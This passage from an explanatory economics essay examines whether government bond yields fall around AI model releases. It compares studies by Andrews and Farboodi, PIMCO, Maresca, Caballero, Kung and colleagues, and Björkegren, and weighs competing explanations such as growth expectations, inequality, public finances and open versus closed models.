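There is good evidence that yields fall in the shorter window around releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner, but weaker evidence that they stay lower for six weeks.

### Good and bad news about AI progress

The forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Andrews and Farboodi used its question about when the first general AI system will appear and checked whether the median answer moved earlier or later around each release.

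A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A better test ranks all 30 releases by the change in the forecast and by the change in yields, then compares the rankings. For 20-year bonds, the correlation is 0.59 in the shorter window, so yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by a larger amount. A correlation that strong is unlikely to arise by chance, but it almost disappears in the longer window.

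If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the "slower" releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases contained some good news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the "faster" releases and 0.5 points around the "slower" ones. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because forecasters already put that probability above 95% by late 2023 and it hardly moved afterwards.

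### How far to trust the pattern

GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse alone might have lowered yields. The results are similar without that date, or without any other single date. Yields also fell around "faster" releases in each of three subperiods, including 2025, which the first version of the paper did not cover. A pattern that exists only by chance tends to vanish in new data like this.

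The timing is more troubling because yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders get early access, but METR, which evaluates AI models, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did. Either news about models leaks widely or something else lowers yields at those times. If the pattern were reliable, traders could profit by buying bonds a few weeks before each expected release, and their purchases should eventually remove the pattern.

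*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the investment firm PIMCO, avoids the problem of long windows with a simpler count. It looks at 43 release days since January 2023 and adds up the changes in the real interest rate that investors expect for a five-year period starting five years later. The rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points on those days, although it rose by about 100 over the whole period. If it typically moves 6 basis points a day, the moves on 43 ordinary days would typically add up to about 39 in either direction, so a fall of 100 is unusual.

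### The implied change in beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls with a model in which everyone can insure against every risk. It works much like the equation r = ρ + δ + γ × g, except that δ covers any event after which money stops mattering, including unlimited plenty as well as extinction. The real rates that bond prices imply for 10 to 20 years ahead fell by 0.098 percentage points at the average release. Investors could have lowered δ by 0.098 points or, if γ is 2, lowered the annual consumption growth they expected by 0.049 points, since 2 × 0.049 = 0.098.

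Andrews and Farboodi conclude that greater uncertainty about growth contributed little to the fall in rates. Such uncertainty could also lower rates, because people save more when the future is less predictable. But it compounds over time, so it should lower rates most at the longest maturities, and rates fell by about the same amount at all maturities.

Over 30 releases, the changes add up to 2.93 points of annual probability or 1.47 points of growth. Both totals are hard to believe. Unless other news kept raising the probability between releases, investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.93%, or a 59% chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years. That probability alone would produce a higher 30-year real interest rate than the 1.6% seen at the end of 2022.

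The estimates and their interpretation have changed since the first version:

| Version | Releases | Fall in annual probability of an extreme outcome | Or fall in annual growth, with γ at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15, in 2023 and 2024 | 0.132 points | 0.066 points |
| September 2025 | 15, in 2023 and 2024 | 0.208 points | 0.104 points |
| July 2026 | 30, from 2022 to 2025 | 0.098 points | 0.049 points |

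In *Pricing Transformative AI*, the earliest version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) wrote that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. By September they had added forecasts showing that some observers were pleasantly surprised by AI progress, and warned that imperfect insurance might explain the falls instead. In the 2026 version they give several explanations in which investors expect faster growth, and conclude that the data can't distinguish between them. The finding that investors treat AI as important for the whole economy appears in all three versions, but the pessimistic interpretation does not.

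### Explanations that point in different directions

Each change of belief in the table could make yields fall when AI progresses faster than expected.

| Explanation | Expected growth | Expected danger from AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI will disappoint or harm the economy | Lower | Unchanged |
| Extinction or unlimited plenty is less likely | Unchanged | Lower, if the change is about extinction |
| AI's gains will go mostly to the wealthy | Higher | Unchanged |
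| AI will make public finances safer | Higher | Unchanged |
| More workers may lose their jobs | Could be higher | Unchanged, apart from displacement |
| A disaster with survivors is more likely | Could be lower | Higher |

A lower probability of extinction can't be the only cause. It would raise the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds with the same payment date by the same proportion. Instead, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to protected ones at maturities of nine years or more. The change is marginally significant at nine years and clearer at longer maturities. Investors may have revised their view of extinction, but they must also have changed their minds about something else, possibly inflation.

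### Gains that go to the wealthy

In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, AI raises growth but pushes the safe interest rate close to zero. The model drops the assumption that everyone can insure against every risk. AI enriches households that own risky assets, but the households whose saving decisions set bond prices don't share those gains, and their wages may become less valuable. They expect to be poorer even as the economy grows, so they pay more for safe bonds. According to the abstract, reprinted by Marginal Revolution, yields fall only modestly at all maturities, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

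By contrast, his 2025 model predicts higher interest rates. Households in it compete for wealth because it also gives them a claim on future AI labour, so they accept a lower productive return on their capital. According to the summary *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, one-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The bond results favour the later model, which predicts lower yields, but they don't prove it, because many other models make the same prediction.

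Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, relies on the tendency of rich people to save more of their income. His long-run interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θ × W)

where W is the wealth of capital owners and θ is the strength of their wish to accumulate more. If ρ is 4% and θ × W is 1, the rate is 2%. If AI doubles their wealth, it falls to 1.33%.

Andrews and Farboodi cite this as a reason for yields to fall on good AI news, but the latest version of Caballero's paper has an intermediate stage in which they rise. While companies are building data centres, their demand for money pushes the interest rate up, and it falls only after enough capital is in place. Good AI news should then raise short-term yields and lower long-term ones. In the data, short-term yields fell too, and among inflation-protected bonds the shortest maturities fell most. Caballero's mechanism may help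 explain the fall in long-term yields, but it doesn't explain the fall in short-term ones.

PIMCO raises another possibility, that workers who fear losing their jobs will save more and buy safe assets. Andrews and Farboodi's test doesn't rule this out, because it concerns uncertainty about the whole economy's growth rate rather than about one person's wages. However, in the Boston Fed's surveys, workers with this fear were more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their pay. So these workers don't seem to be buying the bonds themselves, though their bosses or pension funds might be.

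### Safer public finances

Faster growth could also make the government's debts safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) uses estimates by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on public finances. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue but saves only $43 billion of mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care. Faster growth has the opposite effect. Revenue changes more than spending because taxes rise with incomes, while much of the spending depends on how many people are old or on what Congress decides.

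They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of government debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points. The same article later gives 101 basis points for this case, so the figure is rough. Ten-year yields fell by 9 basis points around the releases in their comparison. Under the 70-basis-point estimate, investors would have had to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.013 points per release to produce that fall. This is much easier to believe than a 0.049-point fall in the growth forecast, if bond traders do respond to distant budget surpluses.

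If government debt became safer, insurance against an American default should become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found little movement in the price of five-year insurance around the releases. This is only moderate evidence against the explanation, because governments can also let inflation reduce the real value of their debts, and default insurance doesn't cover that. Kung and colleagues expect much of the benefit to appear as lower expected inflation and a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up money for a long time. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to the term premium. But frightened savers who want safe long-term bonds would lower the term premium too, so that figure fits either explanation.

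Congress could undo the effect by cutting taxes. Kung and colleagues point out that it did so in 2001 and 2003, after the technology boom of the 1990s had produced budget surpluses.

### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample are closed, meaning that customers can use them but not download them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models. His sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, including models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

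| Change by 15 trading days after release | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Yield on 30-year government bonds | −13 to −18 basis points | +11 to +15 basis points |
| Yield on 30-year inflation-protected bonds | −7 to −10 basis points | +7 to +9 basis points |

When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero. The implausibly large cumulative change in beliefs may therefore come partly from leaving out half of the releases. His strongest evidence is for the difference between open and closed models. The rise after open releases is less certain, and in some of his tests it is no larger than the rises often found after randomly chosen dates.

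Neither a model's quality nor its country of origin explained the difference. Björkegren also found no consistent split by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the effects of open and closed models could cancel each other out in his combined sample. For closed models alone, his estimates are in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi's but are very imprecise.

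The contrast is hard to explain by AI's growing capability alone, since both kinds of model use similar technology. If open models also raise growth, they should improve public finances and lower yields. The contrast is easier to explain by who gets the gains. Björkegren cites research showing that customers can use open models for 70% to 90% less than equally capable closed ones. An open release might therefore spread the benefits to more people, who would have less reason to save. Björkegren also suggests that open models let more kinds of companies invest in AI, which would increase borrowing. No one has directly tested either idea, and the two groups of release dates may differ in ways unrelated to AI.

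### Why yields rose anyway

Government bond yields were at multiyear highs in September 2026, even though they had tended to fall around closed releases. Factors other than AI explain much of this, but AI companies' borrowing may have contributed. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how loans for data centres add to the supply of long-term debt, which competes with government bonds for investors' money. An investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) estimated AI investment at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and compared it to a government stimulus programme.

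MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) is more doubtful that AI debt drives Treasury yields. Investors have started to demand a larger extra return for holding many hyperscalers' bonds instead of the government's, so the two are becoming less interchangeable. Either way, a high Treasury yield can reflect the cost of building AI rather than any belief about what AI will do.

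### What bonds add to a calm share index

Around the same 30 dates, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more than they did around random dates. The bond results are reasonably good evidence that the releases mattered more to the economy than the index alone would suggest, although the evidence would be stronger if the falls began closer to the releases.

The index may not have shown the effect because share prices are noisy. Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that a lasting fall of 0.1 percentage points in pure discounting should raise share prices by about 2%. If the index typically moves 1% a day, it moves about 7.7% over 60 trading days, and even an average over 30 separate 60-day periods would typically be off by 1.4%. Lower expected profits could also have cancelled the gain.

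The bond results also weaken the interest-rate version of the calm-market argument. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reasoned that fear of extinction and hope of rapid growth would both raise real rates, so low rates meant that investors expected neither. Yet yields fell most when forecasters predicted that general AI would arrive sooner. If investors drew the same conclusion from those releases and also expected faster growth, then rates fall, rather than rise, when AI news raises growth expectations, and low rates are poor evidence of low expectations.

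Bond yields can't show whether investors became more or less worried about an AI catastrophe. Yields would fall if investors thought extinction had become less likely, but also if they thought a disaster with survivors had become more likely. Even a lower δ could mean either less fear of extinction or less hope of unlimited plenty.
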